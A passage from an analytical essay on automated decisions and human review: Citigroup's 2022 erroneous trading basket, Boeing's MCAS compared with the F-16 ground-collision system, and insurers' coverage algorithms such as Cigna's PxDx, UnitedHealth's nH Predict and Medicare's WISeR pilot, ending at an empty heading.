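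At 8:56 a single pop-up showed 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling. Most were "soft" blocks, which a trader could override all at once without reading them. The warning that should have covered the value of the whole basket was at the bottom of the list, and because of the missing prices it showed only that the system could not find the value. The missing information effectively counted in favour of the trade, whereas in the benefits cases it counted against a person.

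The trader overrode the soft warnings. A second pop-up gave the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

These warnings provided only nominal review, even though the trader had full authority to cancel. Citigroup had reason to know they were weak. In 2020 its internal auditors reported that nobody monitored whether overrides of soft blocks were appropriate, and a trader involved in an earlier incident said that traders on the desk often got the pop-up because of problems with market data and price limits.

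The "hard" blocks, which a trader could not override, worked much better. They cancelled any single order above $2 billion or 200 million shares. Other automatic controls suspended orders once trading had begun.

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader entered the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancelled | 58 | $248 billion |
| Trading system did not accept | 7 | $7 billion |
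| Automatic controls suspended during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The hard blocks and suspensions together stopped orders worth about 93% of the basket, although many of the suspended orders had already been partly filled. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times what the trader had intended, and lost $48 million. A broad index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes.

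A hard block on the total value of a basket would have stopped the whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, but the firm never extended it to London. Another hard block, on orders too large relative to a share's normal daily trading, would also have stopped the whole basket, but it did not apply to orders that went through the trading algorithms. A third control suspended trading in a share whose price had moved too far. Staff had raised its threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020, and nobody reviewed it afterwards.

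The people assigned to monitor these orders did it poorly. The responsible team was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about large orders. Staff there were phoning around and reading the news to find out why the market was falling. Another monitoring team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team e-mailed a warning at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders, and followed up four hours later.

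But a person ended the incident. At 9:07 the trader opened a risk report to check a junior colleague's entry. The report showed a position of $800 million that would gain if shares fell, and it was growing fast. It should have shown a position of about $1.1 billion that would gain if shares rose. The trader found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the orders at 9:10.

This trader had an expected figure to compare with the actual one, unlike the Knight staff looking at the 33 Account. The trader also had more time, because the algorithm had split the orders into small pieces to sell over the rest of the day.

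The Citigroup case supports the use of automatic limits, provided that someone maintains them. According to the PRA, in May 2021 Citigroup's technology staff switched off a check that duplicated another one, and a software bug disabled several more. The firm then sent an exchange about 600 orders a second for a single share, over a million in total. Citigroup's monitoring staff noticed nothing, because the disabled controls produced no alerts. The exchange discovered the problem, and Citigroup staff then cancelled the order by hand.

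People can also weaken limits on purpose. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders made about 985 changes to the maximum trade size in one of Citigroup's pricing systems without the required approval. Only 31 of the changes raised the limit, but the traders did not know they needed approval.

Within two weeks of the 2022 error, Citigroup had added a $4 billion hard block for baskets in London, cut the limit for single orders from $2 billion to $250 million, and returned the price control to 5%. The two regulators fined the bank about £61.6 million in total. The case was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA.

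### What the rules require

The United States already had a rule meant to prevent what happened at Knight. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, for brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers direct access. These firms must have controls reasonably designed to block orders that would take them over preset credit or capital limits, that appear wrong in price or size, or that duplicate earlier orders. They must review the controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify annually that the controls comply with the rule.

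Knight had been subject to the rule for about a year, and its compliance staff had concluded that it complied. They had listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended, but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 one of Knight's desks had accidentally used test data to quote prices in the live market, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could send wrong orders.

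In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but not that it complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting mistake. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

In June 2026 the SEC proposed repealing several other trading rules and making conforming changes to the market access rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026).

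Britain's rules, inherited from the EU, put more emphasis on testing and on a manual stop. The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys explains that firms must test their algorithms with trading venues and under extreme market conditions, assess their own compliance every year, and have a kill switch that immediately cancels unexecuted orders. The PRA also requires suitable trading limits and systems that prevent erroneous orders. Requiring both a kill switch and limits makes sense because someone has to decide to use the switch, and a limit can be missing or set too high.

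The FCA reviewed ten trading firms and found large differences in how well they met these requirements, with weaknesses in governance and testing (Linklaters, *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls*). In November 2026, it warned wholesale banks to strengthen their controls after failures had led to unintended trading positions and undetected monitoring gaps (Jakubowski, 2026, *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks*).

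## Two automatic flight controls: the Boeing 737 MAX and the F-16's ground-collision system

Some aircraft have software that acts without waiting for a person, as an automatic trading limit does. Two such systems have had opposite results. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX airliner pushed down the noses of two aircraft in 2018 and 2019 until they crashed, killing all 346 people on board. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16, an American fighter jet, takes over the controls to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground, and has saved at least 12 pilots.

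### Why Boeing added MCAS

The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, the 737 NG, and they sit higher and farther forward. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, explains in a summary of its review of the MAX that these engines make the control column feel too light in a few unusual situations, such as close to a stall (FAA, 2020). In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. Regulations require the column to become harder to pull as a stall approaches. MCAS provides this resistance by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

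Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle enough like the NG for pilots to switch without simulator training, according to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, the Indonesian transport safety committee that investigated the first crash.

The original system worked like this:

1. A vane on each side of the aircraft measured the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.
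2. If the pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted, and the angle passed a threshold, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down at 0.27° per second.
3. It stopped after a set amount, at most 2.5°, which took about nine seconds.
4. When the angle fell again, it moved the stabilizer back.
5. If the pilot pressed the electric trim switches, which also move the stabilizer, MCAS stopped. If the angle still read high five seconds after the pilot let go, MCAS started again from wherever the stabilizer was.

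MCAS used only one of the two vanes at a time and did not compare their readings. The aircraft's two flight control computers alternated in running it from one flight to the next, and each used the vane on its own side.

Boeing originally limited each MCAS movement of the stabilizer to 0.6°. It raised the limit to 2.5° after flight tests showed that MCAS needed to move the stabilizer farther at low speeds. The stabilizer could move only 4.2° nose-down in total, so two uncorrected activations could move it the full distance.

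The restart in step 5 meant that small errors could add up. If each activation moves the stabilizer by a degrees and the pilot trims back p degrees, then after n activations it is out of position by

n × (a − p)

With a = 1.5 and p = 1, the stabilizer is 3° out of position after six activations, even though the pilot has responded every time. KNKT points out that a pilot could have avoided this buildup by not trimming at all, because MCAS would then not have restarted. Short corrections were dangerous because they set off the next activation without fully undoing the last one.

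### The pilots' part in the safety case

Boeing rated a false activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", the second-lowest of four severity levels. This rating allowed one such failure per 100,000 flight hours, compared with one per 10 million for a "hazardous" failure. It also meant Boeing did not have to do the detailed analyses used to find dangerous single faults.

KNKT estimates that the MAX fleet had flown about 500,000 hours by the first crash. Over that time, the "major" limit would permit five false activations and the "hazardous" limit 0.05. The design was therefore acceptable only if pilots could safely handle almost every failure.

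Following FAA guidance, Boeing assumed that pilots would notice an unwanted movement and respond within three seconds, trim away the extra force on the column, and carry out a memorised emergency procedure if necessary. Other manufacturers made the same assumptions. The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019) reports that KNKT told the victims' families the assumptions were consistent with industry guidelines but "turned out to be incorrect".

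The National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes simulator tests in which Boeing moved the stabilizer as MCAS would and watched how pilots reacted. Boeing did not simulate a faulty sensor, so the test pilots had only one problem to recognise. A false angle-of-attack reading also distorts the airspeed and altitude readings and sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, so the pilots in the accidents faced several alarms at once.

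The two investigations differ on whether the tests covered the larger movement. KNKT says Boeing simulated only 0.6°, while the NTSB says pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a simulator after the increase and Boeing kept the same rating. Either way, Boeing didn't test repeated activations. Its engineers and test pilots had discussed them and decided they were no worse than a single activation, because pilots would trim out each one.

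In March 2016, Boeing proposed leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manual and the list of differences between the NG and the MAX, and the FAA agreed. Boeing reasoned that MCAS worked in the background, that pilots were unlikely to encounter it, and that an existing procedure would deal with any failure. A regulation also says that the flight manual must exclude information not directly related to airworthiness or not under the crew's control. But MCAS was directly related to airworthiness if safety depended on the pilots' response to its failures, and Boeing had made pilots responsible for supervising MCAS without telling them it existed.

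The pilots also lacked an alert that could have helped. The MAX was supposed to display "AOA DISAGREE" when its two angle-of-attack sensors gave different readings, but the message worked only if the airline had chosen an optional gauge, which Lion Air's aircraft did not have. The aircraft's second sensor gave a different reading from the first, but neither MCAS nor the pilots could use it.

Sensor failures were rare but foreseeable. Boeing knew of 25 stick-shaker activations on 737s during or soon after take-off in 17 years, or roughly one per 10 million flight hours. Most came from faults in these sensors. On an older 737, such a fault gave the pilots misleading alarms, but on the MAX it could also move the stabilizer.

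### Lion Air Flight 610

On 28 October 2018, an engineer in Denpasar, Indonesia, replaced the left angle sensor of a Lion Air 737 MAX. The replacement read 21° too high, most likely because an American repair company had miscalibrated it. A test after installation should have revealed the error. The engineer said the sensor had passed, but the photographs he gave investigators as proof showed a different aircraft.

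On that evening's flight to Jakarta, the stick shaker started at take-off and continued for about 96 minutes. MCAS began to push the nose down after the crew retracted the flaps. The captain had discussed the new sensor with the engineer before departure, and he soon worked out that his own instruments were wrong. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit, warned him that the aircraft was diving. After 12 activations and 3 minutes 40 seconds, the captain used two cutout switches to turn off the electric trim, which also disabled MCAS. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

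After landing, the captain reported the conflicting speed and altitude readings, but not the stick shaker or the cutout switches. The airline's duty manager thought this was an ordinary technical problem, and Lion Air put the aircraft back into service the next morning.

Flight 610 left Jakarta at about 6:20 with a different crew. MCAS first activated when the flaps were fully retracted, and ran for about ten seconds. The crew extended the flaps again, which kept MCAS off, but retracted them about two minutes later. MCAS then activated more than 20 times in about six minutes. The captain trimmed the nose back up each time and held the aircraft near 5,000 feet.

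Meanwhile, the first officer was looking for the unreliable-airspeed checklist, reading it aloud and answering air traffic control. At 6:30:48 the captain asked him to take over but did not mention how much he had been trimming.

| MCAS activates | Nose-down movement | First officer's nose-up trim | Lowest trim reading (5.4 at the handover) | Pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6:31:00 | 8 seconds | 1 second | 3.4 units | Not stated |
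| 6:31:15 | 3 seconds | 5 seconds | 2.9 units | 65 pounds |
| 6:31:27 | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 units | 82 pounds |
| 6:31:43 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 units | 93 pounds |
| 6:31:53 | Until the recording ends a second later | None | | |

The pull on the column eventually reached 103 pounds, above the 75 pounds that regulations allow for a short effort with both hands. The aircraft hit the sea, and all 189 people on board died.

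The pilots on both flights pulled back on the column within a few seconds, about as fast as Boeing had assumed. But they were reacting to the heavy column without knowing that MCAS, a system they had never heard of, was causing it, and they did not consistently use trim to relieve the force.

### Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302

On 7 November 2018, the FAA ordered airlines to use a revised emergency procedure for unwanted stabilizer movements. According to the NTSB, the procedure described the effects of a false angle reading and told pilots to leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight. The FAA had concluded from the flight before the crash that an average crew with no warning could handle the problem. That flight was weak evidence because its crew had a third pilot in the cockpit and a captain who knew about the new sensor, and still needed nearly four minutes. The next crew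 had the same fault on the same aircraft and did not recover.

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa. According to the NTSB's summary of the preliminary findings, the left sensor soon showed 74.5°, about 59° more than the right one. The captain's stick shaker activated, and his speed and altitude readings became too low. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the stabilizer for nine seconds. The captain undid only part of the movement. Five seconds later MCAS activated again, and he fully countered the second movement.

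The crew then discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, much sooner than the Lion Air captain had. But the stabilizer was still too far nose-down from the first activation, and the switches had also disabled the electric trim that could have corrected it. The pilots had to keep pulling on the column to hold the aircraft level. The recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, which suggests someone had switched the electric trim back on. MCAS activated again five seconds later, and the aircraft dived. All 157 people on board died.

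An off switch is much less useful if it leaves the damage in place and disables the easiest way to repair it. The pilots could still trim by hand with a wheel, but critics asked whether it was too hard to turn. The FAA later required Boeing to measure the forces needed to turn it.

### How much did the crews and airlines contribute?

People outside Boeing also made errors in both accidents. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, notes that the Indonesian report lists nine contributing factors and that, although Boeing set events in motion, the crash would not have happened without the other factors. KNKT found that the first officer was slow to find the right checklist and that his training records already mentioned difficulty handling the aircraft. The captain never declared an emergency, so air traffic control gave the crew eight changes of heading while they struggled with the controls.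 If the captain of the previous flight had reported everything that happened, the airline might have grounded the aircraft overnight.

Investigators disagreed more sharply about the second crash. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) gives the probable cause as repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS because of a false sensor reading, as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The NTSB (2022) published its own comments after the Ethiopian bureau left them out of the report. It agreed that MCAS contributed but wanted to add the crew's inadequate use of trim and poor control of engine thrust, according to AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report*. Key.Aero reports that France's accident investigators also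 questioned the findings.

The NTSB also thought that a bird had probably knocked off the sensor's vane. It called the Ethiopian criticism of the missing documentation misleading, because Boeing had told all MAX operators about MCAS four months before the crash. That correction seems fair, and it weakens the idea that better information alone would have made the pilots reliable supervisors.

I think the American investigators were probably right that the Ethiopian crew could have saved the aircraft. But Boeing's safety case required crews to recover almost every time. Three crews are known to have faced the fault before the MAX was grounded. None of them responded as Boeing had assumed, and two lost their aircraft. Training can improve the odds of recovery, but an aircraft's survival after a bird strike should not depend on it.

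### What Boeing changed in 2020

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 and cleared it to fly again in November 2020. It had identified seven problems.

| Problem | Change | What it repairs |
|---|---|---|
| One faulty sensor could activate MCAS | MCAS compares both sensors and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5° | Errors of 21° or 59° no longer move the stabilizer |
| MCAS restarted after the pilot trimmed | It activates once each time the angle becomes high | The pilot's correction no longer triggers another activation |
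| Repeated movements added up | MCAS stops while the pilot still has enough control | Pulling on the column is enough to control the nose |
| Crews could not manage the fault and the alarms | Eight new or revised procedures, and extra training | Pilots know about MCAS and how to respond |
| The sensor alert needed an optional gauge | The alert works on every MAX | Pilots and engineers can see that the sensors disagree |
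| A rare computer fault could also move the stabilizer | The flight computers check for false trim commands and shut them down | Safety no longer depends on a fast reaction |
| A miscalibrated sensor reached the aircraft | Repairers make an extra independent check, and airlines tested every aircraft's sensors before it returned to service | Staff can catch a bad sensor before it flies |

Better training is only one of the items in the table. The FAA also began to require that a safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. This largely relieved the pilots of having to take over when the automation fails, which Bainbridge had identified as the job left to the operator.

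If the sensors disagree, MCAS now does nothing, and the control column may feel too light near a stall. This is a small drawback, because airliners rarely fly that close to a stall, and tests found that the MAX's basic stall behaviour met the rules even without MCAS. The results also suggest that the original version defeated its purpose, because a system meant to make the aircraft easier to handle in rare situations made two aircraft uncontrollable in ordinary ones. Boeing had also hoped to spare pilots extra training, but American airline pilots must now complete special training before they fly the MAX.

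### A system that cannot wait for permission

The F-16's system is designed to stop pilots from flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 fatalities, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* explains that hard turns can make a pilot faint or lose all sense of which way is up, and that pilots can also concentrate on a target for too long.

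Auto GCAS uses a digital terrain map and the aircraft's position to predict whether the aircraft is about to crash. If so, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF to Begin Fielding F-16 Collision Avoidance System*.

A simplified calculation for flat ground shows how late it can act. An aircraft diving at speed v and angle γ, which starts to pull up after a delay of t seconds, loses a height of

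h = v × t × sin γ + (v²/a) × (1 − cos γ)

where a is the acceleration of the pull-up. Take a 30° dive at 200 metres per second, with one second to roll upright and a pull-up of 40 m/s², about four times gravity. The aircraft needs

200 × 1 × 0.5 + 1,000 × 0.134 = 234 metres

If the system had to request the pilot's approval and wait three seconds for a reply, it would have to start 300 metres higher, at 534 metres. Many more normal dives would then trigger a request, and an unconscious pilot still could not answer.

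Acting late also reduces false positives. Fighter pilots often dive at the ground on purpose, and nearly all of them pull up in time, so a system that reacted early would mostly interrupt pilots who were in control. By the time the F-16's system acts, a pilot who was awake and aware of the danger would already have pulled up. A pilot's failure to do so is therefore much better evidence that something is wrong than an unanswered questionnaire from Michigan's unemployment agency. The system was introduced in September 2014 and made its first save within four months, during a steep attack on a ground target. Its programme manager told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it reacted "at the very last possible second".

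The last moment to pull up can come high above the ground. By the same formula, a 60° dive at 300 metres per second needs about 1,385 metres (4,500 feet) of height for recovery. Popular Science reports two cases over Nevada in which the pilots had fainted and the system took over at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet. Both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped to recover the aircraft.

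The system activates without any action from the pilot, who can override it, according to Defence Blog. It can therefore pull up when the pilot is unconscious, which a system that needed approval could not do. Requiring approval would not help a disoriented pilot much either, because someone who wrongly believes the aircraft is flying level has good reason to refuse. The EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* describes how the system saved a disoriented pilot in another fighter, the F-22, over Alaska in 2020.

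People still supervise Auto GCAS, but mostly beforehand. The Air Force, the Defense Department and NASA began developing it in 2007. The Air Force finished operational testing at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida before it began fitting the system to its F-16s in September 2014. Maintenance is also part of this supervision. A photograph in Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows a technician working on the system's components in March 2026.

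The Air Force Research Laboratory credits the F-16's ground-collision system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since 2014. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither organization's page is dated, so the higher figure may be newer. The laboratory also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of the crashes it is meant for.

Counting an event as a save means judging that the pilot would not have recovered alone. That is easy to accept for a pilot who had fainted, and *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes such a case. The count also leaves out any times when the system pulled up needlessly, but a few spoiled manoeuvres would matter little compared with 12 lives.

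### Why the results were so different

| | Original MCAS | Auto GCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to act | One sensor shows a high angle of attack | Terrain data and position together predict a crash |
| Action | Pushes the nose down | Rolls upright and pulls up |
| Likely result of a false activation | The aircraft heads for the ground | The aircraft climbs away from the ground |
| If the pilot objects | Stops, then starts again after five seconds | The pilot can override it |

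Input checking explains much about MCAS, because comparing the two sensors would have kept it off on both accident flights. Input checking explains less about Auto GCAS, which uses more information but could presumably still respond wrongly to an incorrect position.

Limits on authority need a similar qualification, because Auto GCAS has more authority than MCAS did. It briefly flies the whole aircraft. MCAS was so dangerous because its movements could add up and because they pointed the aircraft at the ground soon after take-off. A needless pull-up by Auto GCAS also carries some risk, but usually much less.

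Pilots could override MCAS, but doing so was hard. The trim switches stopped it for five seconds, and the cutout switches stopped it permanently but also disabled electric trim. Pilots also had to work out which of several alarms to deal with first.

Testing for needless activations probably also mattered. For MCAS, this would have meant simulating a false sensor reading, with all the alarms it would trigger, and seeing how ordinary airline pilots responded. For a fighter, it means flying low and diving at targets to see whether the system interferes, because pilots might turn off a system they found a nuisance. The record of saves suggests that the Air Force got the timing about right, but it cannot show how often the system activated needlessly.

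Neither system needed pilot approval to act, and the repaired MCAS still does not. Two systems cannot prove a general rule, especially two chosen because their results were so different. Fighters and airliners also differ in many other ways. For example, fighter pilots deliberately dive toward the ground more often than airline pilots do.

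## Health insurers' coverage algorithms: review in name only, and a dispute over purpose

American health insurers say that their software, unlike the two flight-control systems, needs a person's approval for its most serious decisions. They say it may approve care by itself, but a clinician makes every final decision to deny care on medical grounds. Internal documents from one large insurer show that its doctors spent about a second on each denial they signed.

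### What insurers check, and when

American insurers check medical care at two points. In claim review, the doctor treats the patient and sends a bill, and the insurer decides whether to pay it. In prior authorization, the doctor must ask the insurer for approval before treating the patient. A denied claim leaves somebody with an unpaid bill, while a denied request often means the patient pays for the treatment herself or goes without it.

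Both checks are meant to stop insurers paying for care that is useless, harmful or outside the policy, and they can work. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over, tested prior authorization for regular non-emergency ambulance rides. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2025), the test did not lead to more emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths.

Traditional Medicare pays doctors and hospitals directly and seldom requires permission in advance, known as prior authorization. About half of the people eligible for Medicare choose Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers receive a fixed sum per member and must cover the same basic services. An insurer that avoids paying for a nursing facility stay keeps the money. Traditional Medicare paid an average of $16,000 for such a stay in 2023, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny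 Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care*. The same report counts nearly 53 million prior authorization decisions by Medicare Advantage insurers in 2024.

### PxDx: 300,000 denials in 100 hours

Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, adopted a claim-review system called PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis") more than a decade ago. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described it from internal documents and interviews with former employees:

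1. A doctor treats a patient and sends Cigna a claim that names the procedure and the diagnosis.
2. The software checks whether Cigna's list accepts that procedure for that diagnosis.
3. If the two don't match, it marks the claim for denial.
4. A medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, signs the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.
5. The patient receives a letter, signed by that doctor, which says that the treatment was not medically necessary.

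Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would have taken her about 40 hours at that pace. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It denied that PxDx lets doctors reject claims without examining them, but did not answer detailed questions about the figures. It said it built the system to "accelerate payment of claims for certain routine screenings", and that since patients have already had the treatment by the time PxDx is used, it never denies care. The denial counts and review times come from Cigna's own records, but it was former employees who said that doctors signed denials without reading the claims. No published figure shows what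 share of the denials were wrong.

Former Cigna executives said that an ordinary denial, with a nurse and a doctor reading the file, costs a few hundred dollars, so the company had found it cheaper to pay many small claims without question. In 2014 Cigna added a nerve test to the system's list, expecting to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. If a proper review had cost $200, reviewing those claims would have cost about $3.6 million, more than the denials saved. As with Robodebt, the savings depended on skipping checks.

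Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, received one of these denials for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. An independent reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

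### nH Predict and the length of a stay

Patients who leave hospital after a fall or a stroke often need post-acute care, such as weeks of nursing and physiotherapy in a skilled nursing facility. The company naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, manages this care for insurers. Its software, nH Predict, uses the records of similar patients to estimate what care a patient will need and for how long.

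Senate investigators obtained one such estimate from 2019, which projected that a patient would need 16.6 days. According to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth ended coverage on day 17. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes the case and shows how often UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, denied requests to admit Medicare Advantage patients.

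| UnitedHealthcare | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for skilled nursing facilities | 215,469 | 198,453 | 252,873 | 272,687 |
| Share of these denied | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| Share of all post-acute requests denied | 8.7% | 10.9% | 16.3% | 22.7% |

UnitedHealthcare's denials for skilled nursing facilities rose from about 3,000 to about 34,000 a year. Regulators could not see this increase because insurers had to report only a combined denial rate for all types of care. UnitedHealthcare's combined rate rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%.

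These figures are weaker evidence against nH Predict than they look, because they count refusals to admit patients, while the best-documented use of the software is to estimate how long a patient should stay. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that nH Predict made no decisions about admission. A 2022 company presentation describes staff using it "to determine optimal [post-acute care] placement", but the company says the document is wrong if it implies otherwise. Denials for nursing facilities had also nearly tripled by 2020, before naviHealth took over these requests in 2021, so the takeover can't explain the whole rise.

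The evidence about pressure on staff is more troubling, though much of it is second-hand. The subcommittee cites news reports that UnitedHealth set performance goals requiring employees to closely follow the algorithm's recommendations. An employee with such a goal may be formally allowed to disagree with the algorithm but be penalized for doing so.

### What a 95% reversal rate can prove

In November 2023 the estate of Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth. They allege that the nH Predict software replaced doctors' judgment, and that insurers reverse about 90% of its denials when patients appeal. News stories often misreport this as the software being wrong 90% of the time.

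Government figures on a related question show why that does not follow. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), from the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), reports that 19 insurers denied 12% of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials.

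Out of 1,000 denials, then, people appealed 180 and won 171. Nobody tested the other 820. If a is the share of denials that people appeal and q the share of appeals they win, the share of all denials that would fail on appeal lies between

a × q and a × q + (1 − a)

which here means between 17% and 99%. If half of the unappealed denials were wrong, the overall figure would be 58%.

People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would put the true rate below 95%. But some of the frailest patients, who may have the strongest cases, are the least able to fight an insurer. A reversal also doesn't always prove a mistake, because the doctor may have sent records that were missing from the original request. Reversal rates vary widely too. For inpatient rehabilitation, which is more intensive, some ranged from 14% to 86%, according to the American Hospital Association (AHA).

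Even at the lower limit, insurers wrongly turned away 2% of everyone who asked for a place in a nursing facility. naviHealth denied 14% of the requests it handled, compared with 11% for insurers that did the work themselves, and insurers reversed 97% of its appealed denials. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its own, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. When a company reverses almost every denial that is appealed, whether a denied patient gets coverage depends mainly on whether they appeal.

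UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. When the plaintiffs asked who had developed the software, the company objected that the question rested on the "faulty premise" that the software makes these decisions. The court has not settled the dispute. It dismissed several claims but let the plaintiffs pursue a breach of contract claim because the company's insurance documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records on how it developed, used and oversaw the software, including those of its internal AI review board, but not the source code (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026)).

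By August the two sides were arguing over whether members could recover part of their premiums. The plaintiffs argued that members had paid for a doctor's judgment and did not get it. UnitedHealth wanted to add the defence that customers cannot challenge rates filed with a regulator. In their *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs argued that UnitedHealth was more than a year too late to add it. The plaintiffs had not yet asked to represent all affected members.

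### WISeR: paying vendors for denials

On 1 January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, introduced prior authorization for more than a dozen types of procedure in traditional Medicare in six states. The pilot, called WISeR, covers treatments that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections into the spine. In each state, a private technology company handles the requests and may use AI to do so.

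Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, when a vendor denies a request, CMS pays it a share of the procedure's average cost in that region, adjusted for the quality of the vendor's work. CMS pays only once per patient and procedure, and pays nothing if the doctor later succeeds with a new request or an appeal. A licensed clinician must review every denial, doctors can resubmit as often as they like and ask to speak to a clinician, and CMS audits the decisions. The document does not specify how long the clinician must spend on a case.

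Two of these safeguards are weaker than they sound. A doctor can appeal only after performing the procedure and billing for it, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes. If a patient gives up on the treatment, nobody can appeal and the vendor keeps its payment. The quality adjustment cuts payments by only 5–10% for poor scores, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. A vendor that lost the full 10% could make up the money by issuing 11% more denials, as long as the extra denials weren't overturned. CMS can also withhold payment or expel a vendor, which is probably the stronger deterrent.

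Medicare's AI prior authorization experiment had a chaotic start. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes about 1,000 pages that the EFF obtained by suing CMS, including reports of delays, denials and harm to patients. Two vendors denied over 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* (Hanson, 2026) reports that in February CMS told the New Jersey vendor that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days instead of the permitted three. The vendor accepted responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Hospitals in Washington state said approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they had once completed in about two weeks.

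Other early results are more favourable. In Texas the vendor approved about 62% of requests at first and 84% after physicians reviewed the rest, according to a Washington Post report cited in Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. The physicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests they reviewed, so they were not rubber-stamping the initial results, though it is unclear whether the other 16 deserved refusal.

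WISeR has also reduced use of the treatments it targets. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a *JAMA* study by Neprash and Barnett. In the first six months, spinal steroid injections fell by about 15% in the pilot states relative to others, and the other targeted services fell by about 20%. Untargeted services did not change significantly. The data include patients outside Medicare, so the drop among those subject to WISeR may be larger. But some procedures may only have been delayed, and the count doesn't distinguish patients who avoided a pointless injection from those who missed one they needed.

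WISeR's savings may be modest. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* attributes most of the growth in spending on these services to the rising price of skin substitutes for wounds, and prior authorization does not lower prices. In July 2026 the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a repeal of WISeR, but Congress could still cut off its funding when the current spending law expires on 11 December.

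### How many files can one person read?

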